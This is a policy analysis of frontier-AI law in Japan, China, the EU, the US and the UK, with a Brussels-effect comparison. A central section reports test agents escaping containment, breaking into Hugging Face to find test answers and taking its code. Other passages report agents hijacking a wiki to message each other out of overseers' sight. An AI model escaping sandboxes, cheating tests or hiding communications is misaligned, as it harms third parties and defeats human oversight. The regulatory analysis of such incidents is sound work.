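The export controls could in principle stop a dangerous model before its weights become public. But an automatic licence leaves officials little time to test the model, and models already released are exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the list becomes final. The proposed ban on attack tools is tougher, but it is unclear whether it would cover a general-purpose model that can write malware. Tencent and Moonshot may have removed cyber abilities from their models partly to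 avoid the risk that it would. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing these abilities a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says that no method can remove all the risk.

The filing rules cover only services for the public, so they mostly don't apply to models that a company keeps for its own staff. The April 2023 draft had covered services for any audience. Regulators seem to interpret "public" broadly, and lawyers told Bit Wise that it could include some products for businesses. A laboratory could still use an unreleased model to write code for its successor without filing anything.

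The laboratory might have to tell the Commerce Ministry if it sent the model abroad. The draft list covers unreleased checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) as well as finished weights. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may, according to ChinaTalk, refer to sharing code within a corporate group. A copy sent to the company's own researchers in Singapore could therefore require registration, even though the original in Hangzhou would not.

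This gap matters for the sandbox escapes that Wang Lihong warned about, because the models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests. A Chinese developer would not yet have had to show the CAC an unreleased model at that stage.

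## From voluntary cooperation to penalties: Japan

Japan's AI law of 2025 gives officials little more than the right to ask for voluntary cooperation, whereas Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with its answers. In November 2026 Japan's government outlined an amendment that would add penalties.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The official English outline on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, gives two reasons for the law: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens worry about the technology.

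The first reason seems to have mattered more. In KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, Hiromi Yokoyama, who reviewed the law with Shuo Wang for a journal, says the urgency came from "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". Planned spending also suggests this. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* lists more than 387 billion yen for an AI model for robots and 1.1 billion yen for AI governance.

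The Act also provides for an AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction of government policy. In its December 2025 draft of the first plan, the government warned that Japan's gap with other countries was "becoming more conspicuous year by year", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The government reviewed the plan after only six months. Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks* reported that the new draft, written with models such as Claude Mythos in mind, highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The government adopted the second plan in July 2026.

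Article 16 contains the government's main powers over companies. Officials can collect information on AI development and use, and analyse cases where improper use violated people's rights. They can then give guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Article 7 obliges businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026).

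The strongest measure legislators had in mind was bad publicity. When the cabinet adopted the bill in February 2025, Jiji Press' *Japan Bill Allows Govt to Publicize Malicious Firms over AI Use* reported that the government could publish the names of malicious operators. Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) linked this power to the vague phrase "necessary measures" and called it a potential "name and shame" approach.

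### Why legislators expected companies to cooperate

In December 2024 a government panel recommended legal rules only where voluntary action by companies could not be expected. It also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The case for relying on requests alone rests on four premises, not all of which its supporters stated openly:

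1. Companies follow official guidance because they value their reputation.
2. Foreign developers will also cooperate, because they want to do business in Japan.
3. Officials can wait until AI has caused harm, then investigate and advise.
4. Existing laws cover most other risks.

The premise about reputation is well grounded in Japanese practice. Wang and Yokoyama explain that ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, known as administrative guidance, and that companies care about being seen to comply. But in a paper of 18 November 2026, the Cabinet Office working group reviewing the law reported that some companies did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) quotes the paper at length.

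The paper doesn't identify the companies or the investigations, so the refusals may not have involved frontier models, and the paper itself put no pressure on the companies' reputations. Legislators had intended public naming for malicious operators, and a company that ignores a questionnaire isn't necessarily malicious. The government's evidence therefore shows that requests sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that public naming would fail too.

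Japanese officials have always had less influence over foreign developers, because these companies have fewer long-standing ties to the ministries and the Act gives officials no way to shut them out of the market. Because the companies are unnamed, nobody outside government can tell whether the foreign ones were less cooperative.

The weakest part of the theory is waiting for harm before acting. Article 16 concerns violations that have already happened, and one member of the working group questioned whether officials could use it to demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. Waiting may be good enough for a chatbot that leaks personal data, but not for a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon. Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare, high-impact events.

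The premise about existing laws is partly right, because criminal law and industry-specific rules already cover many people who misuse AI. But the working group's officials found that the industry rules don't cover the companies that provide AI, and members added that nothing regulates the development and testing of models.

### The amendment outlined on 27 November

The working group has seven members, including law professors, a computer scientist and the head of an AI company. It first met on 28 October 2026, and the government outlined a draft bill 30 days later. The amendment would cover providers of high-performing AI services with enough users in Japan. The group is considering an exemption for specialised services that pose little risk, and it is wary of placing the same duties on companies that merely build a covered model into their own products.

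In its paper of 18 November, the group proposed that the law include a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, government powers to make recommendations and issue orders, penalties, and a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute. The paper limits the new duties to severe risks, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

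According to Infobae, which cites the site Startup Fortune, the text of 27 November would require providers to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and to notify the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. If a provider's safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government would issue an order. Only a provider that disobeyed the order or refused a request for information would face a penalty.

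Suppose a chatbot with many Japanese users writes working malware on request. If its provider had installed no filters but added them as soon as officials recommended it, the provider would pay no fine in Japan. In the EU, the Commission could fine the same provider for failing to manage the risk from the start.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying officials, not for how it develops or uses AI. This approach gives an honest company a chance to correct a mistake, but it could be slow in an emergency. Some members had asked the group to consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the paper of 18 November rejected direct penalties.

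It is also unclear whether a company could be fined for hiding an incident. The 18 November paper includes penalties for breaking a reporting duty, which would seem to cover this. But under the later text, as Infobae describes it, a company could be fined only for ignoring a request or an order, and officials can't easily request information about an incident they don't know about.

Press reports have gone further than the official texts on several points:

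| Subject | Official texts | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | No figure; other Japanese digital laws to serve as a guide | 100 million yen, about $627,000 (Nikkei) |
| Inspections of company premises | Government to assess whether it needs this power; any such power to be limited | Possible for companies with weak safeguards (Nikkei) |
| Identity checks on users | Not among the five items of 18 November | Required for AI that is very capable of cyberattacks (Seoul Economic Daily) |
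| Deadline for reporting incidents | Undecided; American state laws cited as examples | No further detail |
| Number of users in Japan | No figure | Providers above a set number (VOV) |

The timetable is also provisional. The government plans a public consultation and wants the Diet to amend the law in its ordinary session of 2027, which normally begins in January. The government must first agree on the details with the governing coalition parties, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

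### Whether a fine could move a large foreign developer

A fine of 100 million yen would be trivial for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 16 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be almost a thousand times higher. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won, which is even lower than the limit reported for Japan. That is about $20,000, or roughly half a minute of the same company's revenue.

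Even so, a small fine might be enough to get developers to answer questions. Replying takes little work, especially for a developer that already prepares similar reports for the EU or California, and a refusal would look bad if the government published it. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister overseeing the review, has said the rules are meant to ensure that officials can collect information about AI when necessary or in an emergency. The amendment could work fairly well for that limited purpose.

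The fine is much less likely to persuade a company to obey an order that is expensive to follow. A developer told to remove a profitable feature could rationally pay 100 million yen and keep the feature. Paying would make less financial sense if officials could repeat the fine for as long as the company refused. The power to block a service in Japan would be stronger still, but it is not one of the five items in the working group's paper.

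Japan recently decided that a similar system was too weak to protect privacy. Companies that broke the personal data law used to face criminal penalties only if they continued after an order from the regulator. In July 2026 the Diet approved surcharges for certain serious violations that harm more than 1,000 people, even if the regulator has not issued an order first, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*. The surcharge corresponds to the money a company received for the violation, so it can grow with the size of the business. If the drafters of the AI amendment use other digital laws as a guide, this law would give them a reason to avoid a low, fixed maximum penalty.

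Any fine would also be hard to collect from a developer abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the working group's hearing on 11 November, the first two through Japanese subsidiaries. A developer with no staff or assets in Japan would be harder to reach. Members of the group warned that Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if officials could not enforce the law abroad, and SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, made the same complaint at the hearing. Members also raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify. The government would then have no provider to send an order to, unless another company offered the model as a service.

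### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The government founded Japan's AI Safety Institute in 2024 to evaluate the safety of AI models. In December 2025 the government planned to double the staff who check AI safety. Strengthening the institute was one of six themes in a Cabinet Office paper of April 2026 on revising the AI Basic Plan.

Under the June 2026 draft of the plan, the institute would evaluate the cyber capabilities of AI and work more closely with developers and foreign agencies to get access to the newest models. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix security flaws, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. This could be useful even if the institute had no power over developers, because a warning that a new model can exploit a certain kind of flaw helps software companies protect their own products.

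The institute currently depends on voluntary cooperation, much as Britain's does. Under the amendment it might also carry out technical investigations for the government, Infobae reports. Officials could then demand information from a developer and have specialists examine the answers. But this power would be weaker than the EU AI Office's right to test the model itself. The working group left open how far the institute's role will grow.

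### The split over enforceable powers

A group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, led by former digital minister Masaaki Taira, wants the state to have enforceable powers. Taira sees frontier AI as a matter of national security. In an interview with Nippon.com in November, he compared the American restrictions on Anthropic's models with a blockade of oil shipments. Importing countries could manage for some months without new oil, he said, but they would lose access to an AI model immediately.

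Stronger Japanese powers would not solve that problem, because a Japanese fine can't make the US government restore access. Taira wants to make Japan harder to do without. He thinks Japanese companies would struggle to compete with models such as Google's Gemini, and he favours investing in AI for robots and in specialised models for fields such as medicine.

Some members of the working group are more cautious. The minutes of its first meeting, which don't name the speakers, record a warning against treating every risk as a matter for AI law and a concern that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. Other members thought the time might have come to require some disclosure by law.

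The companies that spoke at the hearing also disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a service launches, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Anthropic wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries. The working group's paper says Japan should align its rules with those of other countries and protect trade secrets, which suits both companies.

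The government is also trying to remove legal obstacles to using AI. On 24 November, a second panel began discussing who should be liable when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as buying something its user did not want, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. Draft principles discussed at the same meeting treat the use of AI as the starting point for redesigning regulations. Officials may let AI take over some tasks now reserved for lawyers and tax advisers, though humans would keep final responsibility, according to Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI*. A separate regulatory reform council plans to issue recommendations on AI and self-driving vehicles around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

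The two efforts conflict less than they seem to. Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs both the working group on penalties and the panel on liability, and Shiozaki has spoken for the government at both. The working group also says Japan doesn't need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. Most AI rules remain voluntary, including the guidelines under the 2025 Act. The Act still had no binding duties or fines in April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). In August a government panel broadly approved a code that asks companies to disclose their training data or explain publicly why they won't, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* reported.

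Officials will face harder choices when they write the details. A low performance threshold would cover more Japanese developers, whom the government is trying to help, while a very high one might cover only a few American companies. The liability panel aims to report as early as June 2027, so the Diet may have to vote on penalties for AI providers before the panel says who should pay when AI causes damage.

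## One incident under five sets of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. The case is hard for every regime because OpenAI had not released the main model involved, the victim was another company, and nobody was physically hurt.

### What happened and who was told

OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well the models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. They left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

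Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. By then the company had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) recounts the other dates from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. In its July account, OpenAI also mentions contacting a software supplier, the owners of other affected accounts and outside advisers, but does not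 mention contacting a regulator.

### The law in July 2026

The table applies each jurisdiction's rules, as they stood in July, to the case. It does not cover general laws on hacking and data protection, or whether a foreign government could have applied its rules to a company in California.

| | Did the rules cover a model in testing? | Who had to be notified? | Who could demand documents or access? | Who could stop the model? | Possible penalty |
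|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Disputed | AI Office, without undue delay; within 5 days under the Code | AI Office, from 2 August | Commission, from 2 August, on the EU market | From 2 August, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | No AI law; consumer law and export controls could apply | Nobody | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Commerce Department, for foreign users and staff | Depends on the law broken |
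| California | Yes | Nobody, because the incident did not qualify | Nobody; the state receives summaries of internal risks | Nobody | None for this incident; otherwise up to $1 million per violation |
| UK | No AI law | Nobody | Nobody; AISI could ask | Nobody | None |
| China | No; filing rules cover public services | Nobody under the filing rules | Internet regulator, for public services | Internet regulator, for public services | None under the filing rules |
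| Japan | Only through general powers to study harm | Nobody | Officials could ask | Nobody | None |

The EU had the most relevant duties. They had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by investigating, ordering changes or imposing fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A European association of small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". It is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for an intrusion that ended in July. It could more easily fine a company for a failure to report the intrusion that continued into August.

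California's law was in force and covered models in training, but the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The definition of a critical safety incident in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) helps explain why. Nobody was killed or injured, and the agents took another company's code and data, not model weights. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill.

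No other American law required a report either. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Those laws include New York's and Illinois's, which take effect in January and have shorter deadlines than California's but a similarly narrow definition.

If the Code's five days ran from 19 July, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was due by 24 July, and OpenAI had already published its account on 21 July. The main problem was that OpenAI could choose what to put in its blog post, whereas a report to the AI Office must cover the harm, the chain of events and the response. Filing a report carries little legal risk in itself, since the Commission does not treat it as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

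### What the authorities did

The AI Office's requests of 24 August covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. On 9 October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen called a meeting of the EU's scientific panel and spoke about agents that had escaped their developers' control. She later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as an investigation into the hacks. They cover the same subjects as the August requests, so the Commission may not have opened a new proceeding. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, as of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

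The Commission has said more about reports on OpenAI's other incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outsiders can't tell whether that report came "without undue delay", because the Commission would not say when it arrived.

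In the US, the FTC used consumer law much older than frontier AI. It had taken early steps in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports.

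The United States therefore forced the companies to hand over documents even though it has no AI law, but the FTC still needs to show a violation of the laws it enforces. Hugging Face is a business, and OpenAI says the incident affected none of its own customers' data. The FTC might have a better case if OpenAI had misled customers about its safeguards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to. The comparison only partly fits, because OpenAI told its models to attack test targets but not Hugging Face.

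Britain had some warning of what the models could do. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex cyber operations. AISI could not require stronger containment. The main official response came from MPs, who used the incident to argue for new laws.

Chinese officials treated the danger as coming partly from abroad. Twelve days after a senior internet regulator warned about models escaping tests, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. Japan has taken no publicly known step against OpenAI over the incident, though its government began reviewing the country's AI law in October.

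### What pending laws would change

OpenAI has proposed the change that fits the case most closely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as happened at Hugging Face. But developers would not have to report such conduct to the state unless California also widened its definition of a reportable incident.

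California may go further. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the existing law was meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this argument because the law did not require anyone to report one of the year's most important AI incidents through the state's official channel.

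The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover models in development and require companies to report critical incidents within 24 hours, so OpenAI would have had to report by 20 July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Stolen code repositories alone would probably not meet that test, but a model that could break into a well-defended company might.

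The pending rules in China and Japan would not cover a research prototype. China's planned mandatory standard for agents applies only to products for the public, and Japan's draft applies only to services with enough users in Japan. In Britain, the business committee's proposed regulator could pause dangerous training, but the government has not adopted the idea.

### Whether the AI Act applies before release

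The Commission told Soares that providers' duties under the Act apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. In the official's view, the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The difference matters for prevention. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, OpenAI had to manage the prototype's risks before the test began. If they start with the escape, the Commission can ask for a report and better safeguards next time, but it can't fault OpenAI for a badly contained test if the prototype doesn't escape.

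Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which supports the four members of the European Parliament who disagree with the Commission. Hardwareluxx notes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once it reaches another company's live systems. But OpenAI had designed a closed test, and a court might hesitate to treat an accident as a real-world trial.

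Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the prototype never became a product. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU.

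The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is American and found no tampering with the models its users download. Evidence that the agents had reached European customers' private data would make the Commission's case much stronger.

Even if the Commission won this argument, its strongest powers would not help much. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but OpenAI had never put the prototype there and has already deactivated it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can always say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out the protections they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

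The Commission's position is reasonable for incident reporting, because an authority can't respond to an escape it doesn't know about. The Act's text gives much less support for controlling how a company tests a model it never intends to sell. Parliament and the member states could settle the question by amending the Act, which would be safer than relying on a court to accept the Commission's reading.

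### Acting on a model built and run abroad

For every government except the American one, this was an incident between two foreign companies. The EU has the best legal tools for such a case. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach", and that refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine on its own.

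These tools work through the EU market. The Commission can demand OpenAI's test logs and threaten OpenAI's sales in Europe, but it can't send officers into a US data centre to secure evidence or switch off a model. American authorities are better placed to do both, if they have a legal basis. Britain and Japan could only have asked OpenAI to cooperate, even if the agents had broken into a company in London or Tokyo.

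The EU began seeking access to Mythos before the Commission could enforce its rules, and by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access. But a fine could have political consequences, because President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July.

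### If the developer were Chinese and had published the weights

Suppose instead that the agents ran on a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could already download. In the EU, the dispute about release would mostly disappear because the model would already be on the market. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the safety duties, as Arab48 explains. The largest Chinese training runs exceed the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission could presume that such a model was covered. They are well below California's threshold, so the state's law would not apply.

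Stopping the model would be much harder, because the developer could not recall the published copies even if the Commission or Beijing ordered it to. Chinese regulators could take the developer's own chatbot offline in China. The Commission could fine the company, but it might struggle to collect if the company had no assets in Europe.

Responsibility would also depend on who was running the test. Researchers told The Standard that in August 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at AISI. In such a case, the tester knows what happened before the developer does. The Code's deadlines start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so an incident at an unrelated company could go unreported for months.

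Open weights do help regulators and victims. AISI can test such a model without asking Moonshot or Washington for access. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

### If the company used the model but never released it

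Suppose that OpenAI had kept the prototype but used it, for example to write code for ChatGPT. The EU would have a stronger claim than in the real case, because the Commission could argue that the model was essential to a product for others. OpenAI could reply that its engineers would have managed without the model. A model used only to design the next model would be even harder to bring under the Act.

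California would learn more about this model than any other government, because large developers regularly send it summaries of internal risks. But if the model broke into another company and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the incident. China's filing rules and Japan's draft would not apply to the model, and AISI would know about it only if the company chose to mention it.

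Outsiders would also have fewer chances to notice a problem. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion because it was the victim and had good monitoring. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts before outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the problem. Rules for internal models would also need to require monitoring, as OpenAI has asked California to do.

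## How rules spread abroad, and the European Union's attempt

EU rules could change how an American company builds models, even though the European Commission can't inspect a data centre in California. The company might apply the rules everywhere, or other governments might copy them. EU policymakers hoped for this from the start and meant the AI Act to be a blueprint for other countries, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*.

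### Routes from one country to another

Companies can spread a rule even when other places' laws stay the same, which scholars call "de facto" spread. A developer that has changed its practices for one market may find it simpler to use the same practices elsewhere. OpenAI did something similar within the United States when it released a single governance framework to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

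In "de jure" spread, a legislature copies another country's law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives the example of Chile, whose legislators have drawn on the AI Act.

A government can also get other countries to adopt its rules by offering them better access to its market in a trade deal. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed turning CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, into a wider alliance that would cover AI, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She has not said that Canada would have to adopt any EU rules on AI, so this route remains mostly a possibility.

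Technical standards can bring a rule to companies that have never read the law behind it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes safety standards for AI products, and the EU has often influenced its standards for other products. If ISO adopted a European method of assessing risk, a manufacturer in Mexico might follow it simply because customers asked for ISO compliance.

Regulators can also learn from each other through training, shared tests and software. The EU has promised to work with Canada and the UK on evaluating and verifying advanced models. If all three used the same test for dangerous cyber capabilities, they would probably worry about the same models, even if their laws were very different.

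The AI Act also applies directly to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but this protects only the EU market. The Brussels effect begins when such a company gives customers in other countries the same protection.

### Bradford's argument applied to frontier models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the Brussels effect in a 2012 paper. She argued that the EU can change products around the world without persuading any other government, under five conditions:

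1. The EU market is too large for foreign companies to abandon.
2. EU officials are able to write detailed rules and enforce them.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. Customers can't move away to escape the rules.
5. Making a separate version for other regions costs more than selling the European version everywhere.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast early and in detail how this would work for AI. They expected companies to apply parts of the AI Act worldwide, particularly for medical devices and software that manages workers. They thought the same was likely for some general-purpose models, although the Commission's proposal did not yet contain special duties for those.

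They concluded that the EU's share of the AI market was probably at least 15%, based on its share of AI spending (about 20%), software sales (22%) and world output (15%). Developers seem to consider this market worth serving. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

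Even the delays were often partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but software developers could use it from the start. GovAI found no public release that a company delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026.

The study also gives little support to the claim that the AI Act drives models away. It found 68 delays and non-releases across both markets, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

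Regulatory capacity is a weaker point for the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung note that without competent enforcement, companies could ignore the rules even inside the EU, leaving nothing to spread abroad. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 people just before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the summaries of training data that the Act requires providers to publish. Most average scores for transparency were a C, and those for usefulness ranged from C- to D. Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties to check, because anyone can see whether one exists.

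The EU's rules are the strictest in several respects, including the size of the fines and officials' right to test a model. They aren't the strictest in every respect, but the theory doesn't require them to be. Illinois will require an annual outside audit of a developer's compliance, which the AI Act does not, so a company that met all the EU's rules would still have more to do in Illinois.

The condition about customers also holds, at least on paper. An investor can avoid a European rule by moving money to Singapore, but a hospital in Lyon can't relocate. Developers can't avoid the Act by moving either, because it applies to models offered in the EU regardless of where they were trained.

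But customers who can't move may also be unable to give up the product. When the US government's June 2026 order took Anthropic's best models offline, Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that countries cut off from advanced AI "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). If the hospital in Lyon came to depend on an American model, the Commission would find it harder to threaten to withdraw it. This dependence gives developers, and the US government, bargaining power over the EU that makers of toys or chemicals rarely have.

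### The cost of a separate European version

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the last condition into a comparison of profits outside the EU:

profit from the European version = revenue − running compliance costs

profit from a separate version = revenue − running compliance costs − fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of duplication

A company will sell its European version everywhere if that is more profitable than making a separate version for other markets. Suppose the European version would earn $10 billion outside the EU and cost $100 million a year in compliance, for a profit of $9.9 billion. A separate version with fewer restrictions would earn $10.2 billion and have no running compliance costs, but meeting other countries' rules would cost $50 million and a second training run would cost $500 million. Its profit would be only $9.65 billion, so the company would sell the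 European version everywhere. If the two versions differed only in a filter that cost $20 million to maintain, the separate version's profit would rise to $10.13 billion, and the company would sell the European version only in the EU.

The result therefore depends largely on when in development a company has to make the change. Changes to training data or to the basic design force it to split the product early, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A company can make later changes for each region at little cost. The AI Act's duties for frontier models include both kinds:

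| Duty or measure | Can a company limit it to Europe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting copyright opt-outs in training data | Only at high cost | A different dataset needs another training run |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Hardly | The same weights usually serve every region |
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly | The results are about the same model everywhere |
| Sending a risk report to the AI Office | Yes | Other governments don't automatically receive it |
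| Filters, features and release dates | Yes | The company can set them by the user's location |

Europe may export its tests and security measures more easily than its oversight. A Brazilian user benefits if a company fixes a weakness it found while preparing its report for the AI Office. But Brazil's government doesn't get the report, and the company could leave a safeguard off outside Europe.

Companies make separate versions of their products for different markets when it benefits them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services, while others challenged the rules in court.

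The clearest case of a product that was hard to split came in June 2026, when a US order about foreigners cut off everyone because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect US legislation to be stricter than the EU's. They have mostly been right about legislation so far. But the order showed that a developer's home government can have a worldwide effect within days, without a large market or detailed rules.

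### What companies and US states have adopted

The most cited evidence for a Brussels effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that 47% of the companies that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based", and says it is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives to follow the rules.

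This shows that companies are paying attention to the Act, but not that they have changed anything for customers outside the EU. A foreign company that sells AI in the EU has to deal with the Act and might mention it only as a legal risk. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample are European, because companies based elsewhere would be much less likely to mention the Act.

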